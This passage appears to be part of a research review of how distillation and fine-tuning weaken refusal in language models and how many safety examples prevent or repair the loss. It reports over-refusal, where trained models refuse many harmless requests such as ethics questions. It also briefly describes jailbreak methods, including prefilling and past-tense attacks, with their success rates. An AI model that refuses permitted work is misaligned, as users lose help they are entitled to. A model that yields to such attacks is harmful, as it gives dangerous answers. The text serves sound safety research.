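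Thede and colleagues discuss harmful requests mainly for the DPO runs. Refusal on 200 HarmBench requests fell by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models. DPO also reduced accuracy in other languages by about 9% and answer length by up to 6.7%, whereas the Llama models' reasoning fell by only 1.2% and knowledge was largely stable. In these runs, refusal therefore declined more than knowledge or reasoning and about as much as writing style. The Qwen decline is about two requests in 200, which is about as much as the judge models they compared typically disagreed.

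Reporting a loss of refusal as a percentage of the starting score can also make it look small. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests before training, a 7.1% relative fall leaves it refusing 83.6%. The share it fails to refuse rises from 10% to 16.4%, an increase of almost two thirds. Thede and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a model with a higher starting score looks more stable for the same drop in points.

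Thede and colleagues divide behaviors into what a model can do, what it tends to do by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Refusal belongs to the second group, along with length and formatting, and that group changed most. A middle position between the two views is that refusal may be fragile because it is a default tendency, which training can change without destroying any ability. Thede and colleagues often found that models whose defaults had shifted a lot kept their underlying skills. They also point out that such a shift is not always bad, since a lawyer may prefer shorter answers with no emoji.

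The domain of the training data did not explain the losses. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixtures with equally large samples of Tulu 3's general data, some behaviors degraded more, including refusal of unsafe requests, and others less. Refusal degraded more even though the full Tulu 3 collection includes safety examples. General data contain more everyday requests followed by helpful answers, which could teach compliance more directly than legal questions do, but the experiment does not isolate that feature.

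### Ordinary skills can collapse too

The averages that Chen and colleagues report do not separate refusal from other skills. After learning the Countdown number puzzles from a teacher's answers, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 36.4 points across five other tasks, two of them about safety. The total loss was 182 points. In principle, nearly all of it could have come from the two safety tests, or it could have been spread evenly across all five tasks.

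Their AlpacaEval results make it unlikely that safety was the only casualty. The figures are the share of comparisons each model won against GPT-4.

| Starting model | Before | After IFEval | After MMLU | After Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, teacher answers | 41.6% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 41.6% | 43.1% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, teacher answers | 36.5% | 22.5% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
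| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 36.5% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 34.6% |

A model that wins none of its comparisons has lost conversational ability as well as refusal. Narrow training on teacher text almost eliminated these models' ability to compete at conversation, even though conversation does not conflict with compliance and was not trained as a thin layer over a few opening tokens. The damage grew as the training task moved further from ordinary chat, with instruction following doing the least harm and number puzzles the most. This is the pattern we would expect if models lose the skills they do not practice.

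Sabbaghi and colleagues examined safety and helpfulness together. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model for safety, then fine-tuned them on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes, and trained with and without LoRA. In every model, the safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from its starting point grew. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed.

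These results support the ordinary-forgetting view, but they do not show whether safety or helpfulness is forgotten faster. Sabbaghi and colleagues divided helpfulness by each model's initial reward but left the safety reward unscaled, so the two curves have different units. They also found that larger models kept more of both behaviors, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. The larger Qwen models may have needed smaller changes to learn GSM8K. Thede and colleagues compared models from different families, and differences in how those models were trained could hide an effect of size.

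In a separate experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. Models first trained to withstand later fine-tuning ended with 22% higher accuracy on MATH than those trained with ordinary GRPO, so a method that protects refusal also protected a skill unrelated to safety.

### Losing refusal and refusing the wrong things

Kini and colleagues found that distilled students did not refuse less of everything, as we would expect if distillation simply made them more willing to answer. Their audit covered safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They separated distilled models, such as the R1 students, from models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, such as s1.1, although both groups learned from a teacher's text. The table shows group averages.

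| Behavior | Instruct models | Distilled models | Models fine-tuned on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless ethics questions | 0.52% | 32.00% | 82.73% |
| Judges harmless ethics questions correctly | 59.14% | 52.49% | 25.72% |
| Refuses questions about events after its training | 24.52% | 8.15% | 77.39% |
| Leaks private data after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% | 82.72% |
| Leaks private data after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% | 88.17% |
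| Leaks private data with no examples | 86.30% | 81.47% | 96.65% |
| Toxicity score with a neutral prompt | 17.72% | 20.28% | 41.93% |

The distilled models refused more harmless requests than the Instruct models and complied with more harmful ones. They refused almost a third of the ethics questions, which described short situations and asked whether someone had acted wrongly, while the Instruct models refused about one in 200. On HADES, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, the distilled models' safety score was 20%, compared with 80% for the Instruct models.

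Privacy, by contrast, improved. Each privacy prompt contained personal details such as email addresses and credit card numbers, then asked for one of them. The distilled models leaked less than the Instruct models in all three conditions. Kini and colleagues found that the distilled models also refused more often, so the improvement was not just a failure to find the details in the prompt. But the distilled models refused fewer of the questions about events after their training, which they could not answer reliably. With a neutral prompt, the share of their responses that contained stereotyping also rose, from 4.91% to 10.50%.

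The models fine-tuned on traces did not show the same privacy improvement. When given examples of refusal, they leaked private data in 82.72% of cases, nearly four times as often as the Instruct models. They also refused 73.55% of questions about earlier events, which they should have been able to answer, and their accuracy on both sets of questions was close to zero. This looks more like a failure to follow the question format than like caution.

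The comparison models limit what the distilled column can show. Kini and colleagues paired the 1.5B R1 student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was apparently not its starting model, so some of the differences may reflect safety training the student never had. The pairing for s1.1 is sounder, and that group had the most misplaced refusals.

Thede and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. They cut the final question from long prompts and counted how often a model tried to respond, for example by pointing out that the task was incomplete. After supervised training, the Llama and Gemma models increasingly refused instead. An attack success rate alone would not show this increase in refusals.

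### Reasons refusal might still be special

Nearly all training examples show the model answering the user, while hardly any show it doing bad arithmetic or ignoring a word limit. Training on harmless data may therefore actively weaken refusal, while most other skills merely go unpracticed. This could make a student less safe than a model that never had safety training, which forgetting alone would not do. Cho and colleagues found that s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 44.1% of prompts, compared with 26.0% for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. This is consistent with training actively weakening refusal, but the two models differ in size, and a fair test would use the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B.

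The push toward answering cannot be uniform, because Kini and colleagues' students began to refuse harmless moral questions. Rewarding answers also does not always do much damage to refusal, since Cho and colleagues' 32B RLVR model lost little of it.

Another possible reason is that refusal is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal crosses a threshold, and the signal for harmful requests is normally distributed with an average 1.64 standard deviations above that threshold. The model then refuses 95% of harmful requests. If training lowers the average by 1.66 standard deviations, it refuses only 49%. A moderate change inside the model can halve its refusal rate because the signals for many requests end up near the threshold.

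But instruction following works in much the same way, since IFEval gives no credit for partial success. A hypothetical model that meets each of three independent requirements 92% of the time meets all three 78% of the time. If the rate for each drops to 72%, the combined rate drops to 37%. These combined rates are close to s1.1-32B's actual scores before and after distillation. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates conversations from 1 to 10, the same student's score fell only from 8.32 to 7.98. Part of the apparent difference between fragile and robust skills may therefore come from whether a test gives partial credit.

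A cleaner experiment would train a model on two harmless behaviors before distillation, using as many examples of each as of refusal. The model might learn to decline all questions about chess and to end every answer about geography with a fixed phrase. Researchers would then train it on s1's 1,000 questions and measure how much of each behavior remained. If the model began to answer chess questions but kept the closing phrase, the likely reason would be that declining conflicts with compliance. If both behaviors faded as fast as refusal, there would be little need for an explanation specific to safety.

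### Frequency and consequences

Failures to refuse can be rarer than other failures and still do more harm. If s1.1-32B received a million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful and 100,000 had explicit formatting requirements, then at the rates Zhao and colleagues measured, distillation would add about 460 failures to refuse and about 40,000 failures to follow the formatting requirements. Most of the formatting failures would waste a few seconds of a user's time, but one detailed answer to a dangerous request could lead to someone being injured.

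That difference in stakes justifies testing refusal more closely than formatting. Closer testing may also make refusal seem more fragile than it is, because researchers are more likely to find losses in the skills they test. Of the 16 model reports and related studies that Kini and colleagues surveyed, 13 measured safety and only one measured privacy.

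## How many safety examples prevent the loss

Adding safety examples to a distillation set may prevent the student from losing its refusal behavior, and it also tests what causes the loss. If refusal weakens because nothing in the training data counteracts the change, a few examples of refusal may be enough to prevent it. If even a large number fail, the capability data must weaken refusal in a way that such examples cannot easily offset.

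Some researchers mix safety examples into the capability data to test whether they prevent the loss. Others train the student on safety examples after distillation, to see whether the lost behavior can be repaired. Repair is weaker evidence about what caused the loss, because a few example refusals can also teach refusal to a model that never had it.

### Measuring the dose

A dose of safety data has a count, a share of the training examples and a share of the training tokens. Suppose a mixture has $n_s$ safety examples averaging $L_s$ tokens and $n_c$ capability examples averaging $L_c$ tokens. The two shares are

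$$s_{\text{examples}}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_c},\qquad s_{\text{tokens}}=\frac{n_sL_s}{n_sL_s+n_cL_c}.$$

Safety examples' share of the training examples can differ greatly from their share of the tokens, because refusals tend to be short and reasoning traces long. If the training program averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, safety examples count in proportion to their tokens. If it averages within each example first, every example counts equally.

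### Fifty safety examples in s1.1

Yong and Bach added random subsets of STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples, to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B. Each STAR-1 example has a reasoning trace that contains a usage policy and an explanation of how the request violates it. They tested subsets of different sizes, each time retraining from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the original settings.

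With no safety examples, the student's ASR on StrongREJECT was 80.2%. With 50, it was 4.9%, about the same as the starting model's. Using more than 50 could lower the ASR only slightly further, and Yong and Bach report those results only as a plot. Accuracy did not fall on MATH-500 or on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B and tested both students against several attacks. The adaptive attack tailors the prompt to the model, the past-tense attack asks how people did something harmful in the past, and the prefilling attack supplies the start of a compliant answer.

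| Test | s1.1-7B, no safety examples | Llama student, no safety examples | s1.1-7B, 50 safety examples | Llama student, 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Past-tense attack | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Prefilling attack | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

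Although the safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, they also protected the students against attacks not seen in training. The prefilling result is also relevant to the first-token explanation. If the 50 examples had only restored a refusing opening, an attacker who replaced that opening should have undone most of the benefit.

More of the same data seems to help little with disguised requests. A Llama model trained on all of STAR-1 had an attack success rate of 21.4% on WildJailbreak, only three points below the model trained on 50 examples. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data should include adversarial prompts.

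After retraining on the 50 examples, about 37% of s1.1-7B's safe outputs still contained an excuse. But the retraining lowered the model's internal compliance score, so it may have become less likely to comply after making an excuse.

The student may also have learned a new way to refuse. One trace, about writing a computer virus, mentions that "the policies" prohibit malicious software and refers to finding the relevant rule under "Malicious Acts". The student probably learned this wording from STAR-1. The trace also opens by noting what the user is asking, as does the STAR-1 example that Yong and Bach print, so the student may have learned that from STAR-1 too.

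Yong and Bach do not report a test of over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from greater caution in general.

The 50 safety examples are 5% of STAR-1 and 4.8% of the 1,050 training examples. They probably make up a much smaller share of the tokens, because the printed STAR-1 example has fewer than 200 words, while s1.1's reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens. If safety examples averaged 300 tokens and reasoning examples 5,000, the safety data would supply 0.3% of the tokens.

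### A full dose curve

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the number of safety examples in more detail, using ordinary instruction data instead of reasoning traces. They mixed 50 to 1,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture with LoRA.

The table compares safety examples chosen at random with refusals balanced across categories of harm. It gives the attack success rate (ASR) on prompts that include an attack, taken from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench.

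| Safety examples | Share of training examples | ASR, random selection | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.74% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 1.7% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Between 100 and 500 random examples, the ASR is roughly inversely proportional to the dose. Beyond that, the curve flattens.

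A simple model of two opposing pressures would produce this pattern. Suppose each capability example lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by $a$, and each safety example raises them by $b(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of refusing. The factor $1-p$ is there because a refusal example changes little once the student already refuses. The two pressures balance when

$$1-p=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{n_c}{n_s}.$$

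In this model, the failure rate depends on the ratio of capability examples to safety examples, not on the number of safety examples alone. Pham and colleagues always used 20,000 Alpaca examples, so the number and share of safety examples rose together, and their data cannot show which one matters.

Comparing their results with Yong and Bach's gives some support to the idea that the share of safety examples matters more than the number. When safety examples made up 4.8% of the mixture (50 of 1,050 and 1,000 of 21,000), the attack success rates were 4.9% and 7.1%. With 50 safety examples in each mixture, the rates were 4.9% and 50.7%. However, the experiments used different tests, and Llama-2-7B was a pretrained model with no safety training to preserve.

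More safety data can also make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports mixing safety examples into mathematics training for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. After GSM8K training, OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak was 2.94% without safety data and 1.67% at a mixing ratio of 0.1. But as the ratio approached 0.3, Llama 3's score rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. *GR-SAP* suggests that too much added data shifts the model's behavior and blurs its safety boundaries.

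*DataRx* (2026) describes a similar reversal in some GSM8K mixtures. A few examples from the Aegis safety dataset greatly reduced the ASR, but larger shares sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the model overfits to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. Either explanation could be right, and the simple model includes neither effect.

### From 1,000 reasoning examples to 100,000

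If protection depends on the proportion of safety examples, a set of 100,000 reasoning examples would need about 5,000 safety examples to match the mixture that protected s1.1. OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million examples, would need about 60,000. If protection depends on the number of safety examples, 50 would be enough for both.

One reason to doubt that 50 safety examples would be enough in a much larger dataset is that few updates would include one. The original s1 run processed about 16 examples per update. At that batch size, more than half of updates would include at least one of 50 safety examples in a dataset of 1,050, but only about one in 125 would in a dataset of 100,050. Long stretches of training would then pass without a safety example to counter a drift toward compliance.

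The simple model's prediction is more pessimistic. If 50 safety examples limit the failure rate to 4.9% with 1,000 reasoning examples, then with 100,000 reasoning examples, 1,000 safety examples would limit it only to about 25%, and 50 would not limit it at all.

But in this model, every capability example does equal damage. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, most of the safety loss came in the first ten updates. If later examples do little further harm, the number of safety examples needed should grow more slowly than the dataset.

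Guo and colleagues' repairs suggest that the number of safety examples needed grows more slowly than the dataset, since an Alpaca dataset 50 times as large needed only five times as many. If the same trend applied to s1.1, roughly 330 safety examples would protect against 100,000 reasoning examples. But two repair experiments are a weak basis for this forecast. The OpenThinker students also became less safe as their datasets grew, although other features of the data changed too.

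The largest mixture in the dose curves above has 21,000 examples, so the curves do not establish how many safety examples prevent the loss. Pham and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for much smaller or larger datasets. A direct test would be to train the same starting model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 traces from one source, adding 50, 500 or 5,000 safety examples to each set.

### Which safety examples work

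The effect of safety examples depends on their content as well as their number. Pham and colleagues sorted their examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In ten trials with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most, more than safe answers that engaged with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

Choosing refusals from a balanced range of harms helped further, especially at small doses. 150 balanced refusals work about as well as 200 random ones would, judging by the nearest smaller and larger random samples in the table above. Another method, which selected refusals by their similarity to known categories of harm, cut the average harm score by 41% with 100 examples. The paper's abstract gives this as 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000.

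Plain refusals also did better in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. This study mixed in no capability data, so it tests only whether the teacher's safety answers helped. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Student | Jailbreak success before | After all answers | After simple refusals only | GSM8K before | GSM8K after simple refusals |
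|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 55.3% |

Llama's small rise after training on all the answers was not statistically significant. With only simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, but Gemma did not. Even with better selection, all three lost between four and nine points of mathematics accuracy.

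Reasoning students also need safety examples that show them what to write in the trace. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues repaired the 7B R1 student, training on refusals with empty traces left the average attack success rate at 63.3%, while training on refusals with short reasoning from GPT-4o lowered it to 7.3%.

In the same study, the result depended heavily on the test. Training on R1's own safe answers lowered the 7B student's attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 20% on plain questions, but only from 66% to 54% when the same questions were asked using the PAIR attack. Training on firmer refusals, which R1 wrote under instructions to refuse at once, lowered the ASR to 4% without the attack and 12% with it.

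A teacher's safety answers can also harm a student that already refuses well. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to repair Qwen3 and R1 students with several datasets, including the SafeChain training set, which consists of answers from DeepSeek-R1. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 41.2%, and Qwen3-8B's from 4.5% to 39.0%. Yang and colleagues found a similar rise for Qwen3-8B, from 5.8% to 38.3%.

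In Lee and colleagues' tests, the 8B R1 student improved slightly, from 54.0% to 46.3%. Two 8B students that began far apart therefore finished within eight points of each other, possibly because both learned the teacher's way of handling such requests, including its hesitation.

Yin and colleagues selected examples by the student's behavior instead of the answer's content, keeping the 700 with the largest refusal cliffs. They report this as 1.7% of their roughly 40,000 safety examples in one place and 1.3% in another, but 700 of 40,000 is 1.75%.

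| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench ASR, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak ASR, 8B / 7B | MMLU-Pro, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Largest refusal cliffs | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |
| Selected by a judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Selected by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
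| All | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |

The 700 examples gave most of the benefit with the smallest loss of general knowledge, but the comparison did not include a random set of 700. Since 50 random STAR-1 examples were enough for s1.1, a random 700 might have done nearly as well here. The small number of examples, rather than the selection method, could explain the result.

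### Over-refusal and lost reasoning

Training on refusals alone can make a model refuse almost everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports this in five models that handle Arabic. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the two Qwen models reached that level by step 30. Adding helpful examples reduced the problem, but the best mixtures still refused 14% to 23% of harmless requests, along with about 90% to 93% of harmful ones.

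The proportion of harmless examples in the mixture also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, raised the number of harmful prompts in the safety data from 50 to 465 while keeping the amount of general data fixed. The general data's share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share reversed most of the increase. The test had only 34 harmless prompts, but the effect was in the same direction as in the Arabic results.

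Zhang, Loye and colleagues used 100 harmless questions from XSTest to limit over-refusal. Without them, the 7B student's average attack success rate (ASR) was between 1.3% and 2.0%, depending on the kind of trace, but over-refusal reached 54.7%. With them, the ASR was between 4.0% and 7.3%, and over-refusal was 12% or less. They measured over-refusal on the other 150 harmless XSTest questions, so it may be higher on less familiar prompts.

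The wording of refusals in the training data also affects the student's behavior. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements with training on the reasons for refusing. At every number of examples from 256 to 2,048, training on the reasons alone led models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

The table shows how repairs to the 8B R1 student affected harm and reasoning. All of the repairs added safety data after distillation. The harm column gives the ASR or the rate of harmful answers on the named test, and the benchmark in the reasoning column varies by study.

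| Safety data and study | Harm, before → after | Over-refusal | Reasoning or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, all weights trained (Yang and colleagues) | StrongREJECT 37.3% → 0.3% | 5.2% → 25.2% | GPQA 46.0% → 43.4% |
| STAR-1, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | StrongREJECT 54.0% → 3.5% | 0.4% → 12.0% | Average 67.7% → 64.5% |
| Refusals with one fixed trace, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | StrongREJECT 54.0% → 0.6% | 0.4% → 50.0% | Average 67.7% → 62.9% |
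| Student's own refusals, LoRA (Lee and colleagues) | StrongREJECT 54.0% → 26.5% | 0.4% → 1.6% | Average 67.7% → 67.6% |
| R1's firm refusals (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) | PAIR 82% → 14% | 2.6% → 5.3% | Average 47.2% → 41.9% |
| 700 largest cliffs (Yin and colleagues) | JailbreakBench 32.0% → 5.0% | — | MMLU-Pro 42.7% → 41.7% |

The two STAR-1 rows suggest that the effect of safety training depends on more than the number of examples. The two studies' results differ more for other students. Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate after training on STAR-1 was 44.8% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 6.8% in Lee and colleagues'. The 7B R1 student's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell to 0.2% in the first study but only to 47.9% in the second. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, so the same 1,000 examples probably changed their students much less. The studies also used different judges for over-refusal.

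Reasoning losses tend to grow with the amount of safety data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that training s1.1-7B on more ordinary safety data after its reasoning training moved it further from its previous behavior and lowered its reasoning ability.

Lee and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a teacher's refusals should cost more than the student's own. Let $q_0$ be the student before safety training, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its answers to a prompt that a safety filter accepts. For any distribution $r$ over acceptable answers,

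$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,q_0)=-\log\alpha+D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,q_0^+),$$

where $q_0^+$ is the student's own distribution with the rejected answers removed. If the filter accepts 20% of the student's answers, any safe target lies at a divergence of at least $-\log 0.2\approx 1.6$. The student's own safe answers reach that minimum, and a teacher's answers add to it whenever they are distributed differently.

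To collect enough of a student's own refusals, Lee and colleagues told the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. This instruction changes the answers somewhat, so the training data only approximate the refusals the student would give without it. In the table, training on the student's own refusals preserved its reasoning almost perfectly but reduced harm far less than training on STAR-1 did.

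The side effects of mixing are less well documented than those of repair. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data while helpfulness stayed stable, and *DataRx* reports that lower attack success rates generally came with more over-refusal. The 50-example result still needs a test for over-refusal in a distilled reasoning student.

### What a small dose implies about the cause

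Adding refusals to the distillation data can prevent the loss even if their absence didn't cause it. The small number needed is consistent with the idea that distillation weakens refusal because the data contain no refusals, but added refusals would also offset damage from overwritten response openings, learned compliance or unfamiliar text.

Refusals with empty reasoning traces failed, which also counts against the simplest version of the missing-data explanation, that any refusals would be enough. The 7B R1 student needed examples of reasoning that ended in refusal. This fits the view that the reasoning itself matters, although the student apparently did not start from a safety-trained model.

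A small dose would also be enough if distillation only suppressed refusal, since a few examples could keep the intact refusal mechanism in control. Mixing cannot test this directly, because the protected version of s1.1-7B was never damaged and so provides no evidence of what survived in the original. Small doses also work in models with no earlier safety training to recover. In pretrained Llama-2-7B, 500 examples cut ASR from about 58% to 8.7%.

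If refusal survives training on harmless data, a safety-trained model should need fewer safety examples than a pretrained one. Pham and colleagues come close to testing this with Llama 3, using a harm score from 0 to 4. With 100 random safety examples mixed into the Alpaca data, the Instruct version scored 0.83 and the pretrained version scored 1.80. The pretrained Llama 2 scored 1.84 with 100 examples and needed about 300 to reach 0.83. If the pretrained Llama 3 follows a similar curve, it would need about 200 more safety examples than the Instruct version to reach the same score.

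That advantage suggests some refusal behavior survived. But the tests of these models used only 50 and 100 safety examples, so it is unclear how harmful each model would have been with none. The Instruct model may have started with a large advantage and learned from the added refusals no faster than the pretrained one.

Lee and colleagues' experiment with self-generated refusals supports suppression more directly, although it tests repair rather than prevention. Qwen3-4B wrote its own training answers, and learning from them reduced its harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%. The model must already have been able to write suitable refusals. But the instruction had told it which prompts were harmful, so it may have lacked the judgment of when to use them.
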